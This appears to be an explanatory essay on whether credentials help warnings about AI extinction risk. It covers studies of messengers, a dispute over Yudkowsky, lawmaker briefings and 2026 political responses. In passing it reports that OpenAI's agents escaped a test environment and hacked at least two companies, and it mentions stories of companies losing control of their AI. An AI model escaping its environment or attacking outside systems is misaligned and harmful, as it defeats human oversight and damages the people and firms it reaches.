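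Credentials can matter little to a listener who finds the message too extreme, as a case from September 2026 shows. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two researchers still at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly said much the same. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

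A rule of dismissing extreme predictions saves time, because most of them are false. But it would also dismiss a true one, no matter who made it, so a doctorate would not have helped Yudkowsky much with a listener who followed this rule.

### Testing the messenger

No well-known experiment has compared how people respond to the same warning about AI when it is attributed to a scientist, an executive or an activist. The closest studies vary both the message and the speaker.

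In a 2022 pilot, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, the organisers picked authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 of them rated eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. They preferred technical pieces written for a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's essays came first, and a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra. In their comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

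This suggests that philosophers and other outsiders put researchers off, but the organisers hadn't hidden the authors' names, so participants could have been responding to the names, the style or the claims. One reader pointed out that the two least popular pieces were also the most direct about extinction. The ranking also doesn't follow credentials closely. Russell finished in the middle, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on deep learning at OpenAI, came sixth. A talk by Vael Gates about interviews with roughly 100 AI researchers came second, though participants may have been kinder to it because Gates helped run the study.

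*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people surveyed before and after a March 2026 Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them.

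The experts may have seen flaws that newcomers missed, or they may have already known the arguments. An audience that size probably included few experts, so 20% could be one or two people. The event also had no comparison group, and everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Still, the newcomers' response suggests that people without the usual credentials can persuade the public.

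Researchers could cheaply test whether the source of a warning about AI affects how credible people find it. They could write one paragraph of warning, attribute it at random to Hinton, a company executive, a campaigner or nobody, and ask people how likely they think the danger is. They would need about 1,500 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 45% agreement. Testing AI researchers would be harder, since most of them don't answer surveys.

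### The argument over Yudkowsky as an advocate

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million for work that now consists largely of warning about AI risk. Sabien defended MIRI's early arguments in the online discussion of the appeal, and the discussion turned into a dispute over whether Yudkowsky helps his own cause.

One commenter thought that Yudkowsky damages the credibility of AI risk research. The commenter wrote that he has no training or engineering experience in deep learning, and that some specialists say he gets its basics wrong. The commenter considered this important because the whole debate depends on whether deep learning produces minds so unlike human ones that they would almost certainly kill everyone. The commenter also accused Yudkowsky and others at MIRI of responding to criticism by getting angry and trying to humiliate the critic, which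 the commenter considered bad enough in a research group and worse now that MIRI had to persuade people. The commenter thought politeness shouldn't protect Yudkowsky from questions about his competence, because donors could give the same money to the world's poorest people instead, and because he had acknowledged that his preferred policy might make wars more likely.

Sabien replied that the low opinion of some specialists proves little, since a few people with medical credentials think vaccines cause autism. He said people who intend to defer to experts should look at the balance of expert opinion, which he called fairly split. He said he trusted Hinton, who has reservations about Yudkowsky but doesn't think people should dismiss Yudkowsky for lacking a particular technical skill. Sabien also found the split itself alarming, pointing out that nuclear physicists don't disagree wildly about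 what will happen inside a reactor. He thought it strange that critics demanded an airtight case that superintelligence is dangerous instead of an airtight case for building it.

The commenter answered that these were two separate questions. Hinton agrees that AI might cause extinction, but as far as the commenter knew, he had never vouched for Yudkowsky's grasp of deep learning. This was a fair reply. Sabien made good points about the burden of proof, but they concern what to do about AI, not what Yudkowsky understands. The commenter had not shown, however, how many specialists share the low opinion of Yudkowsky, or that his reputation had reduced support for MIRI. Another participant didn't think expert opinion mattered much either way, because the members of a college group had been right to worry about AI years before most specialists did. Sabien agreed that people who can examine the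 arguments don't need to count experts.

The accusation about manners is hard to check because it depends on people's memories. In the comments on MIRI's appeal, one person described old Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and a colleague. The commenter later found the exchanges, saw that the account had gotten important details wrong, and told readers to treat it as unreliable.

The appeal raised $1.8 million from individual supporters, or $3.4 million with matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That was a little over half the target, but MIRI calls it the strongest fundraising result in its history. Yudkowsky's reputation evidently hasn't driven away the people who already support him. The commenter was worried about everyone else, though, and a fundraiser provides little evidence of what they think.

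### What lawmakers respond to

People who brief politicians on AI risk have learned to rely on the credibility of prominent researchers. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she writes that she lacks the authority to make the case convincingly on her own. She expects lawmakers to ask "How so?" if she opens by saying that AI could cause extinction, so she instead reads out the 2023 statement on extinction risk, hands over the list of signatories and explains who Hinton and Bengio are. About one in three of the lawmakers then publicly supported ControlAI's campaign.

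She didn't try the other approach on a comparable group, so nobody can say how much the names helped. Her account shows how outsiders and established scientists can depend on each other. Hinton's and Bengio's names help persuade people to listen to her. She then explains the problem partly in words she credits to Leahy and his colleagues, that AI is "grown, not built". She also takes advice from Yudkowsky on how to explain an idea to people with different backgrounds.

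*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed the campaign by February 2026. Staff and MPs had told García Martínez at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread from colleague to colleague. MPs who signed at that stage may have been relying on other MPs more than on any scientist. García Martínez also attributes the growing support to visible harms such as deepfakes and to how fast AI was improving.

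In 2023, American legislators cited experts on AI risk and also heard from people outside academic machine learning. At the July hearing where Bengio testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal described extinction as a threat that many people with first-hand knowledge had raised, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. MIRI's chief executive submitted a statement to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" that November (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement*). In another statement to the forums, the policy analyst Hodan Omaar cited a survey for the claims that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's original scenarios had drawn criticism and that it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible. She called Yudkowsky an AI researcher and did not raise his education as an issue. The Canadian Parliament later heard from Leahy and Bourgon as well as the professors Krueger and Tegmark,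 according to Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*.

Sanders at first relied on well-known scientists when discussing AI risk. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he cites a public discussion with Hinton. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that at his April 2026 panel he pointed to the 2023 statement and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. By August he could point to events, and his letter to three technology executives (Sanders, 2026) opens with stories of companies losing control of their AI, including the escape of OpenAI's agents the month before.

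### Where things stood in 2026

In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that the whole human species is in imminent danger. The article cites no survey for this, but the claim is compatible with Grace's results. A researcher who puts the long-run chance of catastrophe at 5% can also agree that nobody has scientific evidence of imminent extinction. Hank Green, who had made a sponsored video about AI risk, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly".

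On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach affected Sam Altman "viscerally", and that he began talking about pacing AI development. A week later AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the following day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

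These signatories have the experience of building AI that critics had found missing in Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They were still a small share of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
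| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Many of the employees who didn't sign work in sales or administration, or had not yet seen the letter, so the table doesn't mean that 96% disagreed. Mowshowitz says that senior and well-known employees signed at a much higher rate. Anthropic's lead is unsurprising because the company attracts people who worry about AI. The letter asks only for the ability to slow down, which someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could also want.

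In September Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, first reported his private briefing on 16 September. Sanders announced no speakers from AI companies, although executives had featured prominently in the Senate's 2023 forums. Hinton brought the strongest credentials. Cotra's qualification was that she had investigated the July breach and worked out what had happened, The Next Web reports. Senators could value her findings regardless of where she had studied.

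None of this had produced a law. Both Sanders and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon spoke at a Future of Life Institute conference that month, according to AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026). But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action after Coxon's warning, yet House leaders planned only a narrow bill on data centres before the election. By then the executives of leading AI companies were asking for regulation themselves, so a shortage of credentialed messengers can't explain the delay.

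### Did outsiders slow acceptance or make it possible?

Some people think Yudkowsky and his circle set the subject back by making it look like science fiction. There is some evidence for this, since researchers in the 2022 pilot complained of philosophy and speculation, and Krueger remembers academics who found the subject fringe. But researchers neglected AI risk long before Yudkowsky wrote about it. Turing, Wiener and Good all raised the danger, and many of the computer scientists in Michie's 1970s poll took it seriously, but no research field followed. Russell had every credential a critic could ask for, yet he warned his colleagues for about a decade before 2023 without winning most of them over. Perhaps they associated him with the outsiders, but they also had a simpler reason to ignore him, since AI systems couldn't yet do very much.

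Others think the outsiders made later acceptance possible. They kept working on the problem when almost nobody else would, and Bostrom's bestseller drew on their writing. They also helped persuade wealthy donors, who, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, spent hundreds of millions of dollars and created a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. When language models made the subject urgent, some researchers had already thought about it. Academics had mostly not done this work in the decades after Good published the central idea in the 1960s, though with that idea already in print, they might have done it later without the outsiders' help.

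Progress in AI explains the timing better than either account. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds when they saw what language models could do, the employees' letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Sanders began his August letter with incidents. But people drew different conclusions from that progress. LeCun watched the same models improve and remained unafraid. Those who came to fear losing control of AI could draw on an existing explanation of the danger, much of which came from people without the usual credentials.

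AI progress was most likely the main reason AI risk research gained acceptance, and outsiders most likely did more to prepare for that acceptance than to delay it. The claim about outsiders is less certain because researchers who quietly avoided the subject in 2012 left no record of why. Interviews with senior researchers who took it up only after 2023 might recover some of those reasons, though people who change their minds don't always remember accurately why they once thought otherwise.
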